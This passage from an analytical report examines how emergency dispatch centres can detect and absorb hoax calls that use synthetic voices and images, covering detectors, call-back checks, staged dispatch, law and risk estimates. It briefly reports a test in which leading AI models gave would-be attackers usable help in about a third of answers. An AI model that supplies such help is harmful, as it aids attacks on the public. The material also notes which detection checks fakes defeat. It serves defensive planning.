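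Detectors do better on the kinds of report where fakes are common. Suppose a region gets 1,000 reports of gunmen, of which 100 are true, 800 are hoaxes by people using their own voices, and 100 are hoaxes with synthetic voices. The same detector flags 113 reports, of which 95, or 84%, do have synthetic voices. Only about two of the flagged reports, or 1.8%, are real emergencies. That is above the 0.5% threshold for a full response in the earlier example, but low enough to justify holding the cars for a one-minute check. If one of the 100 true callers used a speech-generating device, that share would rise to about 2.6%, high enough that the cars should leave before the check.

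About 89% of the 887 unflagged reports are hoaxes, compared with 90% of all reports, because most of the hoaxers used their own voices. A call-taker would therefore be wrong to trust a report much more because the detector didn't flag it.

### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Another approach is to ask the caller to do something that voice-cloning software imitates badly, such as whispering or talking through a cupped hand. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 such tasks, called challenges, using recordings from 100 volunteers and 1.6 million imitations made with cloning software. Its detector ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip 56% of the time on ordinary speech, barely better than guessing, and 88.7% of the time on the ten best tasks.

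On a harder selection of the clips, listeners were right 72.6% of the time, or 79.4% with the machine's advice. Accuracy reached 84.5% when the machine also decided the cases listeners were unsure about. The machine alone scored 87.7%, so human involvement slightly reduced accuracy on these clips. Such tasks also go out of date. Mittal and colleagues found that a newer voice converter defeated six of the nine tasks in an earlier study.

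The researchers had banks and similar businesses in mind, where an impostor pretends to be a particular customer. But anyone can call an emergency line, so a hoaxer can use his own voice and pass every test.

Real callers may fail the task. Someone hiding in a cupboard is probably already whispering and can't speak loudly on request. A stroke can slur speech, and a child or a person with little English may not understand the instruction. The 100 volunteers were not in danger, so the results don't show how often a terrified person would fail. The task also takes time, which matters less once the call-taker has sent the cars, but they could still use those seconds to find out where the gunman is.

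Call-takers can also test a report with ordinary questions. The Iowa Department of Public Safety advises them to repeat questions because the answers may expose inconsistencies, and warns that hoaxers may begin with a long account that sounds scripted. Repeating questions works against recordings and careless callers, but a language model can give consistent answers throughout a call. Questions about the building are harder to answer from far away, unless the answers are online. To check the answers, the call-taker usually has to talk to somebody who is there.

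### Pictures and video

Two kinds of label can help show whether a picture is fabricated. A provenance record is a signed history of how the picture was made and edited. Cameras and editing programs that follow the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and Google support, attach this record to the file, and the signature exposes later tampering. A watermark is an invisible pattern that an image generator adds to the picture, such as Google's SynthID. Matching software can often find it even after someone has compressed the file.

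If a picture of a burning tower block contains an AI image generator's watermark, the control room has good reason to doubt it, although someone may have used AI only to sharpen a real photograph. A valid camera record of the picture's origin makes it more credible but can't rule out a staged scene.

A missing provenance record doesn't show that a picture is fake, and a missing watermark doesn't show that it is genuine. Most phones and cameras don't write provenance records, social networks and messaging apps often strip out those that exist, and many free image generators add no watermark. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 pictures, 20 of them fake, and that 5% of the genuine pictures and none of the fakes have a provenance record. Among the 951 pictures without a record, 2.1% are fake, compared with 2% overall. A centre that distrusted every picture without a record would distrust 931 genuine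 ones.

These tools also can't be used without the file. In Daejeon the city had the fake wolf picture. Checking it for a watermark would have taken seconds and might have helped if the man's software had added one. In Fountain the picture probably never reached the dispatcher, so a warning would have had to come from the messaging app on the mother's phone.

### Checking the place

Call-back works best with some preparation. CISA advises centres to collect contact details for likely targets in advance and store them in the dispatch system. If a request for help at a likely target's address comes from a number that isn't on file, the call-taker rings the stored number. CISA also suggests agreeing a code word with people who have been targeted and changing it regularly. The word can help confirm a householder's identity, but staff shouldn't treat someone as suspicious for forgetting it, because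 people may not remember it in a real emergency.

People often ignore calls from unknown numbers. Kowdley and colleagues describe signing a 911 centre's outgoing calls so that its name would appear on the recipient's screen, which should persuade more people to answer. One of the three presenters works for TransUnion, which sells this service. Some calls will still go unanswered, as they did in Fountain and Lawrence.

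The next check is whether a second witness reports the incident. Kowdley and colleagues list a lone report among the signs of swatting. Suppose a report of gunfire in a busy library has a 10% chance of being true, and that a second call would come within two minutes for 95% of real shootings there but only 5% of hoaxes. The chance that the report is true then falls to about 0.6% if no second call comes in that time, and rises to about 68% if one does.

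Software that can fake calls from extra witnesses would make this check much weaker. If hoaxers faked a second call in half of their hoaxes, that call would raise the chance that the report is real to only about 17%. Call-takers should therefore give more weight to a call that the phone network locates at the library than to one from an internet number with no location.

Cameras are a strong check when the control room opens the feed itself, because the hoaxer can't control what it shows. Shop footage settled the case of the faked patrol-car video in Lake Mary. But no school has a camera in every room, and an empty corridor on one screen doesn't show that the rest of the building is safe.

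Drones can film places that have no cameras. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, and the pilots can sometimes tell dispatchers that no patrol car is needed. A drone would have been well suited to checking the reports about the burning truck in Manila or the bridge in Lancaster, since both were outdoors. It is much less useful for checking a report of a gunman inside a school, where it might show only a calm car park.

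### Which checks will last

Müller and Choong's machine detector scored 94.5%, close to the 95.5% of the detector in the 2021 study. However, it correctly classified only 83.7% of clips from one of the newest kinds of voice system, which produces speech much as a chatbot produces text. Detectors also often fail on unfamiliar voice systems, so a centre that doesn't update its detector for five years should expect worse results. Human listening looks like the weakest defence, because players of the same game caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, which anyone can use.

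Call-back, cameras and drones don't depend on how convincing the fake is. Call-back also copes well with many calls about the same incident, since ten calls about one school need only one check, while a detector has to judge all ten voices. Call-back works best for places with staff on duty. A report of a shooting in a private house at two in the morning may come with no other witness and no camera, and an unanswered phone could mean the family is asleep or dead, so officers have to go and look.

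## Keeping units in reserve, sharing records and prosecuting

When officers have to check a report in person, dispatchers can still limit the harm a hoax does by deciding how many to send and who covers the rest of the town. This works however convincing the fake is, because nobody has to recognise it.

### Holding some cars back

The simplest method is minimum cover, which requires dispatchers to get a supervisor's approval before letting the number of free cars fall below a set floor. In the town with ten patrol cars, four of them busy, a floor of two means sending four cars to the school instead of five. According to the earlier table, everyone else then waits an average of about 4 minutes for a car instead of 17. If the attack is real, the fifth car reaches the school late or not at all.

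An eleventh car would let the town send all five and still keep the wait at 4 minutes. But a week has 168 hours, so staffing one car around the clock takes about five officers, allowing for leave and training. At $100,000 an officer, that costs $500,000 a year. If a false report does $5,000 of harm, as assumed earlier, the car would have to prevent the harm from 100 hoaxes a year to pay for itself. A town that size is unlikely to get so many, so it would have to justify the car mostly by its use on ordinary busy nights.

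A cheaper reserve consists of officers whose current work can wait, such as those taking a statement about last week's theft. Chino used officers from a briefing this way, but had no plan for tracking them. Writing down who can be recalled and which radio channel they should use costs almost nothing.

### Sending a few cars first

In a staged response, the nearest one or two cars find out what is happening while the rest wait. The harm from this delay depends on where they wait. Suppose that at a real attack the first two cars provide 70% of B, the harm a full response prevents, and the other three provide 30%. If those three stay across town until the first two report back, they arrive perhaps six minutes late. At the rate used earlier, a tenth of the benefit lost per minute, the delay removes 60% of their share, or 18% of B. If B is 200 times C, the loss from a wasted response, that is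 36C.

If the report is false, holding the three cars saves nearly all of C, because the last cars to leave cause almost all the extra waiting. Staging is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the report is real is below about 2.7%. If the three cars instead drive towards the school and stop a minute away, still free for other calls, the delay in a real attack amounts to only 6C, and staging is worthwhile if that chance is below about 14%. The 14% figure is slightly too high, since cars bunched around a school take longer to reach calls elsewhere.

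American police have good reason to distrust any plan that involves waiting. At Columbine High School in 1999, officers held a perimeter until specialist teams were ready, and a wounded teacher bled to death inside. Forces then began training the first officers on the scene to go straight in. In Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, more than 370 officers came to a primary school, but well over an hour passed before they stopped the gunman. Staged dispatch needn't repeat this, because only the later cars hold back. But officers under stress may treat "confirm first" as "wait outside", and the first pair goes in with less help close behind.

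Staging makes most sense at an address that hoaxers have already used. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Swatting Registry Best Practices Act of 2025* (2026), would have the Attorney General publish guidance on voluntary registries for people at high risk. Registrants would give their address, phone numbers and perhaps a code word, and dispatchers would see an alert when a call concerned that address. If a check then suggested a hoax, officers could stage, use a loudspeaker or ask the people inside to come out.

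A leaked registry would expose the names and addresses of threatened people, so the bill calls for encryption, restricted access and a log of who looks at each entry. It also calls for training against relying too heavily on registry data. A person who has been swatted five times can still have a real burglary. The bill was introduced on 22 July 2026 and went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *To establish a registry to reduce swatting, and for other purposes* (2026).

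### Borrowing cars and watching likely targets

Fire services routinely move engines into stations that a large fire has emptied. In the 1970s the operations researchers Peter Kolesar and Warren Walker developed a method for New York's fire department to choose which companies to move. Police can do the same with patrol cars. If a town has five of its ten cars at a school, and a neighbouring town with the same number of cars and the same workload lends it two, the first town's mean wait falls from 17 minutes to 81 seconds. The neighbour's mean wait rises from 3 seconds to 27.

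Borrowing cars from a neighbouring force fails if that force is searching a school too. The cars also take time to arrive, so a dispatcher who asks for them only when no local cars are left may get them 20 minutes into an hour's search. Visiting officers may not know the streets or share a radio system, and units from several Norwegian police districts coordinated badly during the 2011 attacks.

Guarding likely targets defends specifically against diversion hoaxes. Thieves in the eight American cases targeted six banks and two jewellers, so a dispatcher could start with a short list. But if only one hoax in 1,000 covers another crime, a car parked outside a bank during every large call would be wasted in 999 of every 1,000 hoaxes. Having the cars already held for cover wait near the banks would waste less, because they remain free for other calls.

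The evidence that a visible police car deters criminals comes from ordinary street crime. Cody Telep and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Sacramento, California, in which officers made unpredictable stops of about 12 to 16 minutes at crime hot spots. Serious crime there fell compared with similar places. An armed robber with a plan may be harder to deter, and the officer on guard is at risk, as the wounding of the Chino officer shows.

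### Automated triage in New Orleans

Keeping patrol cars in reserve doesn't help callers who can't get through. New Orleans uses AI to shorten the queue, but only for calls about car crashes. OPCD, the agency that runs the city's 911 service, described the system in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The AI takes a call only if responders already know about a crash, every call-taker is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

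Callers hear that they have reached New Orleans 911 and are asked whether they are calling about the crash at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns them to the queue for a person. Callers who say yes learn that the centre knows about the crash, and can then hang up or stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report. The centre keeps the recording and the usual call data so detectives can find witnesses later.

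The system had been running since autumn 2023. In July 2026, the Shreveport Times reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls. OPCD called the article misleading, but many people questioned whether a bot should have such a sensitive job, according to *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026). A spokesman for the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana told Poltorak that the group wasn't currently looking at AI in 911 and was paying more attention to police drones.

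The design sends doubtful cases to a person, so most mistakes delay help rather than prevent it. A false "yes" is more worrying. A frightened caller might agree without following the question, or might say "yes" when reporting a second crash around the corner. A caller might also hang up without mentioning that a child is trapped, thinking the centre knows. OPCD reports that its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but does not give an error rate in its statement.

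The system would not stop the hypothetical flood of 150 calls about a fabricated picture of a burning tower block. People who see a picture online ring from all over the city, so few would be within 200 metres. A centre could drop the distance rule, but the rule makes it likely that callers mean the same incident. Without it, a centre could easily confuse two fires on the same night.

### What centres write down

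Centres need procedures like these before the call comes in. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey with APCO found that a significant number of centres had no written procedure for swatting, and that many offered little or no training on it. The report gives no figure for either. Staff whose centres trained them were more confident about spotting suspicious calls, but confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and centres that train may differ in other ways.

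Record-keeping was also patchy. Of the 766 respondents, 277 said no central authority or outside agency tracked their swatting incidents, and 445 wanted a national database. Most (598) told local investigators after clearing the scene, but only 152 notified the FBI and 99 told state homeland security teams. Counties also label the same kind of hoax differently, with one logging a "false alarm" and another "terroristic harassment", and short-staffed centres often skip the detailed record because the next caller is waiting.

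These gaps help a hoaxer who works across county lines. The Public Safety Threat Alliance describes a caller making hoax calls to five neighbouring counties from the same virtual number, and no centre linking the calls until tactical teams are on the scene. If each county sends five cars for an hour, the hoaxer uses up 25 car-hours. A shared log could save up to 20 of them, because every county after the first could compare the call with earlier ones.

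Dispatchers can use the log before anyone has proved that a call was a hoax. A person who reports seeing a gunman in one library at noon can't be watching another gunman 40 miles away at 12:10. Suppose 10% of reports are real, and that 30% of hoaxers but only one genuine caller in 1,000 use a number from which someone has already reported a gunman in another county that day. A match then lowers the chance that a report is real from 10% to about 0.04%. A genuine caller's number can still match if a hoaxer displayed it on an earlier call, so dispatchers should respond to a match by quickly calling the site before the cars leave, not by refusing to send any.

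Phone numbers can identify only callers who reuse them, but a log can also match other details, such as the script about a gunman in a library that was repeated in the August 2025 university calls. Analysts at CIS watched some of those calls as they happened and warned police, and an entertainment company that was also threatened avoided evacuating. This is the best evidence that sharing information can prevent a disruption, although it comes from the organisation that did the sharing.

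The FBI has run a national log of swatting incidents since 1 May 2023. Its flyer, FBI (2023), says the log gives a real-time picture of each incident from start to finish. Police agencies and fusion centres (state and local offices that pool intelligence) can take part voluntarily if they have access to an FBI portal. ABC News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting* reported 129 incidents in the first weeks. The total passed 300 by September 2023, according to WSMV's *A Tennessee congressman introduced a federal bill* (2026), a rate of about 720 a year. The APCO respondents alone reported at least 1,821 incidents in a later 12-month period, so unless hoaxes more than doubled, the log was missing most of them.

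The FBI publishes no yearly count. Many call centres were still asking for a national database more than two years after one opened, which suggests that it either doesn't reach them or is too slow to help during a call. In August 2026 the FBI described recent incidents as part of a coordinated effort against many places at once, a pattern that is easiest to see in a shared log.

### The law in late 2026

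No federal statute names swatting, so American prosecutors use several others. *School Swatting* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes the main ones. Sending a threat of injury across state lines carries up to five years in prison. Another law covers threats and false information about bombs. Cyberstalking also carries up to five years in most cases, but it requires at least two acts and an intent to harass or harm a particular person, so it fits a caller with a grudge better than one who picks a school at random.

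The federal hoax statute is the law closest to the offence. It carries up to five years in prison, or life if someone dies, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1038*. Courts must also order offenders to repay state and local governments, and non-profit fire and rescue groups, for the cost of responding. The statute also lets anyone with response costs sue, according to the text published by TRAC, a research group that follows federal enforcement. These rights are worth little against a teenager like Filion, whose 375 hoaxes would come to nearly $1.9 million at $5,000 a call.

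The hoax statute applies only if the false report describes one of a list of federal crimes, including terrorism and offences with firearms or explosives. A fabricated picture of an ordinary house fire may not qualify. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* (2025) would extend the statute to any false information sent by phone or online that suggests a crime or a danger to health or safety and could reasonably be expected to cause an emergency response. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, rising to 20 years if someone is seriously injured and life if someone dies.

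The bill doesn't require the offender to contact the emergency services, so it might cover the daughter in Fountain, Colorado, who escaped charges partly because her mother made the 911 call. That would close a gap in the law for hoaxes that someone else reports, but it would also expose a teenager to a federal felony for a joke sent to a parent. Courts would have to decide when a prankster should have expected the police to come.

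Congress has considered anti-swatting bills since at least 2016. The House version of the *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup. States have moved faster. Kentucky raised its penalties in 2022 and let courts order restitution, WSMV reported. In Michigan, a false report of a crime is a 93-day misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony carrying up to five years if someone is hurt and 15 if someone dies, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Reminds Residents of Potential Punishments for Swatting* (2026).

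British prosecutors also choose charges to suit the facts. A Welsh court sentenced Callum Dare, 26, to two years and three months for encouraging malicious communications and possessing articles for fraud, according to SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026). Dare made no calls, but he helped to run Doxbin, a site for publishing people's private details, and shared montages of police responses to inspire more hoaxes. One of those hoaxes was a false report of nail bombs and hostages at a Cardiff hotel. In South Korea, obstructing official duties by deception carries up to five years in prison. The offence covers any sort of emergency, so police could arrest a man over a picture of a wolf.

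### Whether prosecution deters

American sentences for swatting commonly run from two to five years. Filion got four years. A 21-year-old in Washington state got three years after being convicted of four felonies (Justice Department, *Bremerton Washington, man sentenced to 3 years in prison*). A member of a group whose call led to a man's death in Tennessee got five years (Justice Department, *Serial Swatter Sentenced to Sixty Months in Federal Custody*). A Florida court sentenced a 16-year-old to four years in state prison for calls he made at 14 (Get the Coast, *Baker teen sentenced to 4 years in prison for multi-state swatting incidents*).

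Foreign callers can be prosecuted in the United States. *Romanians Sentenced in Massive Swatting Ring That Targeted Public Officials* (2026), from the conservative news site Townhall, reports a two-year federal sentence for the Romanian leader of a ring that targeted politicians, churches and journalists. The Congressional Research Service describes a British man whom Spain extradited to the United States, where he received a five-year sentence. But it notes that the United States has no extradition treaty with some countries.

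An official quoted in WHYY's *Villanova University 2025 swatting hoax* hoped that the charges over the university calls would deter others, but the record so far gives that hope limited support. Filion was sentenced in February 2025. One founder of the original Purgatory had pleaded guilty by April, according to the Justice Department (2025), and another did so in July. In August, people using the group's name carried out its best-known campaign. Less than two weeks after prosecutors announced charges over that campaign, hoax threats locked down more than half a dozen schools in Tennessee. The prosecutions clearly didn't deter everyone, though there might have been more hoaxes without them.

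Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Filion's sentence works out to under four days per call. Someone who expects a 1% chance of four years in prison faces about 15 days on average. Doubling the sentence adds 15 days, while raising the chance of capture to 10% adds about 130. The U.S. Department of Justice says that swatters often believe they won't be caught. Shared records could therefore deter them more than a longer maximum sentence, because investigators could use the records to link calls that no single county would investigate in depth.

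Arrests also help even if they deter no one, because a caller in custody can't phone schools. But they often come late. The FBI alerted Welsh police to Dare in 2019, seven years before he was sentenced.

### What AI companies can do

Voice companies can make it harder to clone someone without permission. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard to ensure the speaker had agreed. Stronger checks would help with fake kidnappings, which copy a relative's voice, but not with the typical school hoax, which can use any unfamiliar voice.

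Providers can also keep records that connect a clip to an account. In January 2024, an artificial voice resembling President Biden's told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Researchers traced it to ElevenLabs, a voice company, which suspended the account responsible. Image companies' records could help too, since Daejeon police examined their suspect's AI use before arresting him. Such records help to solve a case after police have already sent out cars.

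Companies that sell conversational phone software could block calls to emergency numbers by default. US law already prohibits artificial-voice calls to emergency lines, except in an emergency, and the FCC confirmed in 2024 that this covers AI voices. The block would need exceptions for speech-generating devices and for phones that detect a crash and call 911 with an automated message. It would also need to cover non-emergency police numbers, because hoaxers often call those instead.

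Refusing requests works less well for pictures, because adding a man to a photograph of a kitchen is harmless in nearly every case and the software can't tell who will receive the result. A visible label would have been more useful to the mother in Fountain, who had only the picture and an unanswered phone to judge by. People who run freely available models on their own computers can avoid both labels and blocks, but they still need a phone company to connect their calls.

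## How large the risk is

The case for a town paying for an eleventh patrol car, or for Congress widening the hoax statute, depends partly on how much harm diversion hoaxes do. No agency has published an estimate, but multiplying four numbers gives a rough figure for the expected annual harm: how many people try a diversion each year, how often the emergency services believe the false report, how often the missing units change what happens at the second scene, and how much extra harm follows when they do.

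These figures are for the United States, where most of the evidence comes from. Researchers have measured some steps in the chain, but most of the numbers are assumptions. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the multiplication.

### How many people try

Nobody counts diversion hoaxes, so the estimate has to start from counts of all hoaxes, which are poor. The Week's *A 'swatting' epidemic* (2024) reported that police had submitted more than 550 swatting attempts to the FBI's national log between its opening in May 2023 and early 2024. Campus Safety's *School Swatting Threats* (2024) reported that a database run by the researcher David Riedman listed at least 723 swatting attempts against schools alone in 2023. The FBI refused to release its total for 2024, according to The Center Square's *FBI Won’t Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025).

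The figure from the survey of emergency communications staff is higher, at least 1,821 incidents in a year, or about 2.4 per respondent. If all of the country's roughly 5,700 centres had incidents at the same rate, the total would be about 13,500. That is probably too high, since the survey was voluntary. A reasonable middle estimate is 10,000 hoaxes a year, with a range of 2,000 to 15,000.

Only a few of these hoaxes are used to cover for another crime. The seven dated robberies and burglaries described earlier happened over 13 years, about one every two years. If news searches find one such case in 20, the true number is about ten a year, or one hoax in 1,000. If they find half, the number is about one a year, and if they find one in 100, it is about 50.

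Hoaxes were already increasing before convincing artificial voices became cheap. Fox News reported a former FBI agent's estimates that swatting incidents rose from 400 in 2011 to more than 1,000 in 2019, or about 12% a year. Similar growth since then would therefore not be evidence that AI caused the increase.

### How often the report is believed

All eight of the false reports used to cover thefts got a response, but a diversion that the police ignored would probably not have made the news. Purgatory, the group behind the university hoaxes of August 2025, had numerous failures. The estimate assumes that emergency services act on 80% of diversion hoaxes, with a range of 50% to 95%.

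If 80% of plain hoax phone calls already succeed, even a fake voice or picture that fooled everyone would raise the number of successes by only a quarter.

### How often the missing units matter

Weisburd (2021), in *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention*, used the exact locations of Dallas patrol cars throughout 2009 to measure what happens when officers leave an area. Police often go where crime is high, which makes it hard to tell whether their presence reduces it. Weisburd therefore looked at times when officers left their own beat to answer calls elsewhere, as they also do during a hoax. A 10% fall in police presence led to a 7% rise in crime in that beat.

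Suppose a town has ten crimes a day and a hoax takes half its police off patrol for an hour. If the Dallas effect grows in proportion, crime in that hour rises by 35%, which is about 0.15 extra crimes, or one for every seven hoaxes. At that rate, 10,000 hoaxes a year would lead to nearly 1,500 extra crimes that nobody planned. However, this estimate extrapolates a long way, from a 10% fall in patrols to a 50% fall, and some of those crimes might otherwise have happened later or somewhere else.

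Other research suggests a smaller effect. Blanes i Vidal and Mastrobuoni (2018), in *Police Patrols and Crime*, used GPS devices worn by officers to study extra patrols in more than 6,000 small areas, and found no matching fall in crime. Both findings could be right, because adding a patrol to a quiet street may help less than removing the only patrol car hurts. Ozebek (2026), in *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals*, reported that hoaxes were slowing the response to real emergencies in Southern California. Police forces could test that claim with their own data by comparing response times during and outside hoaxes.

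These studies concern ordinary offenders who happened to face fewer police. A robber who deliberately draws police away should benefit more, but bank robberies are short and many robbers escape without a diversion. The estimate for robbery assumes that the absence of the diverted units affects the outcome in 25% of the cases where police believe the hoax.

### Four threat models

The table gives a middle value for each link, with the range in brackets. Every row uses the 80% chance that the fake is believed. Harm includes deaths, valued at $10 million each as before.

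| Threat model | Attempts a year | Chance that missing units matter | Extra harm if they do | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 10 (1–50) | 25% (10–50%) | $100,000 ($10,000–$1 million) | $200,000 ($500–$24 million) |
| Sabotage of infrastructure, without a state | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 10% (5–30%) | $20 million ($1 million–$100 million) | $80,000 ($250–$6 million) |
| Terrorism | 0.02 (0.005–0.1) | 20% (5–50%) | $50 million ($10 million–$300 million) | $160,000 ($1,250–$14 million) |
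| State operation in peacetime | 0.1 (0.02–1) | 20% (5–50%) | $50 million ($1 million–$500 million) | $800,000 ($500–$238 million) |

The real uncertainty is somewhat narrower than each range, because the ends assume that all four links are at their lowest or highest together, which is unlikely.

Robbery is the only row with known cases. The harm is usually the money taken, but the Houston jewellers lost more than $1 million and the Chino robber maimed a police officer. The figure of $100,000 per case therefore allows for an occasional very bad outcome.

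For sabotage, the table assumes one attempt in 20 years that uses a hoax as cover. In December 2022, gunfire at two electricity substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, with no known hoax. Attackers who can leave before the police arrive gain little from a diversion, so the chance that the missing units matter is lowest in this row.

The terrorism row assumes five deadly attacks a year in the United States, one in 250 of them accompanied by a diversion hoax. None of the cases described so far is a terrorist attack that began with a hoax. Because most shootings are over quickly, a slower response would mainly harm people already wounded. Commanders may also be harder to divert during a suspected terrorist attack. According to GNET (2024), an academic network that studies extremism and technology, emergency responders now train to treat attacks as potentially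 complex and coordinated. The 2011 Oslo bomb likewise brought more police to Utøya than would otherwise have come.

States have the money and staff to combine a hoax with something worse, but the evidence that they have done so is thin. James Turgal, an FBI veteran, suggested to Good Morning America in 2023 that some swatting calls might be an international effort to find weaknesses in American policing and exhaust first responders. The estimate of one attempt in ten years is a guess, and it could be five times too high or ten times too low.

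Pro-Russian networks can get a fabricated picture to a large audience soon after an attack. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, the Pravda disinformation network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries, and it was viewed more than 10 million times, according to Intersec (2026). The image was meant to change what people believed about the attack, and it gave emergency services no reason to send resources anywhere.

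Wartime use doesn't fit in the table because nobody can sensibly put an average dollar figure on it. An army would probably attempt deception often, its opponent would check reports against radar and drones, and one success could decide a battle.

### Which numbers matter most

The middle values for diversion hoaxes add up to about $1.2 million of harm a year. Ordinary swatting, at 10,000 hoaxes a year and $5,000 each, does about $50 million. On these assumptions diversion hoaxes account for roughly 2% of the combined harm, so ordinary swatting is the main reason for a city to prepare for hoaxes.

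In every row, the extra harm per success affects the result most. In the state row it ranges from $1 million to $500 million, a factor of 500. The number of attempts comes next, varying by a factor of 20 to 50. The chance that an attempt is believed matters least, varying by a factor of less than two.

Whether AI makes diversion a larger problem depends mostly on whether it leads more people to try. Synthetic media can also make a false report more convincing, but the chance that responders will believe one is already close to its maximum. Synthetic media do little to change how much harm a robber or terrorist can do once the police are elsewhere.

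### Does AI add anything to a plain phone call?

Synthetic media may add little to the risk, because a phone call, a note or a recording was enough to draw the police in the robberies.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, make a broader version of this argument. They judge a technology by its capability, its availability to terrorists and its effect, and conclude that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. For example, the Provisional IRA used a pocket timer in bombs that was made to remind motorists about parking meters. They also note that leaders warned for years about terrorist cyberattacks, but researchers can't confidently attribute a single destructive one to a terrorist organisation. They argue that focusing on an imagined threat takes attention away from real ones.

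This is good evidence against a sudden change, but it bears less directly on hoax calls because the article covers propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and attack planning. Its criteria also seem to favour synthetic voices, which are cheap and easy to use, though a plain call may still be more reliable. According to the article, terrorists have always been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, and a hoax call is a form of communication.

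*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It quotes the same article in support, so the two are not independent opinions.

One argument that AI will matter more is that it lets criminals work at greater volume. CETaS, the security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, says in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025) that criminal groups benefit from being able to automate their work and scale it up quickly. Fraudsters gain from volume because each extra victim may pay. Volume helps a robber much less, because he needs only one believable report to send the police to the other side of town. It matters more to people who want to overload emergency services or sell hoaxes, though one person can already do a lot of this without AI. Police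 in Virginia Beach traced the number behind one swatting to 45 calls in 20 states, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach police warns of rise in dangerous swatting hoax calls*.

A stronger argument for concern is that synthetic media could make several sources appear to confirm a false report. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) also treats a lone call as a warning sign, which would be less useful against a hoaxer who could supply several voices and a matching picture. Chatbots could add another apparent source, since Intersec notes that they often repeat viral posts, including fabricated ones, when people ask about a live incident. False confirmations made matters worse at Villanova and in the Daejeon wolf search, but no public case involves one person coordinating synthetic calls and images to fake an emergency.

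The best-documented effect of synthetic media is to deceive honest callers. People who believed fabricated pictures or cloned voices have sent armed police, fire engines and search teams to the wrong place. This suits a planned diversion badly, because whoever made the fake can't control whether or when somebody calls. When the caller is lying, a synthetic picture can also make the report harder to check. In St Petersburg, Florida, in October 2025, a woman supported a false report of burglary and sexual battery with a ChatGPT image of a man who didn't exist. Officers, rescue staff and a detective responded, and the investigation included forensic DNA collection, according to the AI Incident Database's *Emergency responders*. The same page lists a police search in Santa Ana, California, for a venomous snake that existed only in a picture. It lists no fabrication that covered another crime.

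AI would also let hoaxers talk to call-takers in languages they don't speak. INTERPOL reports that romance scammers use synthetic tools to write and translate scripts, and that bots can keep up a false persona with little human help. AI translation is unlikely to make much difference to English-speaking countries, because so many foreigners can already make a hoax call in English. But a country such as Estonia may have had some protection because its language has only about 1.1 million speakers. The bomb threats that reached Baltic schools in 2023 came by email, which needs less fluency than a phone call. No known hoax call has used AI translation, so this is a forecast, but AI translation is the change most likely to affect countries that have had few hoaxes.

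The two positions lead to very different estimates of harm. If AI only makes fakes slightly more convincing, raising the chance that they are believed from 80% to 88%, the expected harm from diversion robberies rises by a tenth, from $200,000 to $220,000 a year. If AI instead leads to ten times as many attempts, raises the chance of belief to 92%, and doubles the chance that the missing units matter because reports from several places draw in more cars, the harm is 23 times the original $200,000, or $4.6 million a year. Most of the difference comes from the assumed tenfold rise in attempts, for which nobody has evidence.

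Tests of what AI models will tell an attacker don't settle how large the risk is. In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published results from testing 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reported that about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. That is a reason to doubt that safety controls will stop terrorists from using AI, but it doesn't establish that they need AI for a diversion, since a hoax call requires very little knowledge.

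### What official assessments say about diversion

Fricke and Townsend-Drake (2025) wrote the report *Artificial Intelligence in Cities* for the Counter Terrorism Preparedness Network, which city authorities use to share advice. They warn of "auto-generated calls en masse pulling resources to one geographic area" during a real attack elsewhere. They call AI-generated swatting a more pressing concern than attacks on driverless cars, which take far more skill.

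The report's evidence is a February 2023 hoax at Boulder Valley School District in Colorado, which it says used an AI-generated voice and gunshot sounds. No attack took place elsewhere, so the case supports the claim that hoaxers use these tools, but not the claim that they use them to divert responders from a real attack. The report gives no probability, but says that low-tech attacks with knives, guns and explosives are still more likely and that new kinds of attack using AI have been slow to appear. Paul Martin, who contributed to or reviewed the report, also wrote the sceptical article on terrorism and AI with two others.

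An official from Europol, the EU's police agency, was among the contributors and reviewers too, but that doesn't make the warning Europol's own. Europol's *Caller ID Spoofing* (2025), a paper on faked phone numbers, is mainly about fraud. It describes swatting in one sentence as a dangerous form of harassment and mentions neither diversion nor artificial voices.

The Alan Turing Institute's work also concentrates on other harms. CETaS found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but growing fast, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. A later CETaS report is more relevant because it covers the aftermath of terrorist attacks and other crises. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, the report counted at least 15 major crises accompanied by such threats between July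 2024 and December 2025. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes the report's concerns about disinformation, incitement to violence and damage to democracy. Fakes that circulate while responders are busiest could also misdirect them, but neither account describes that happening.

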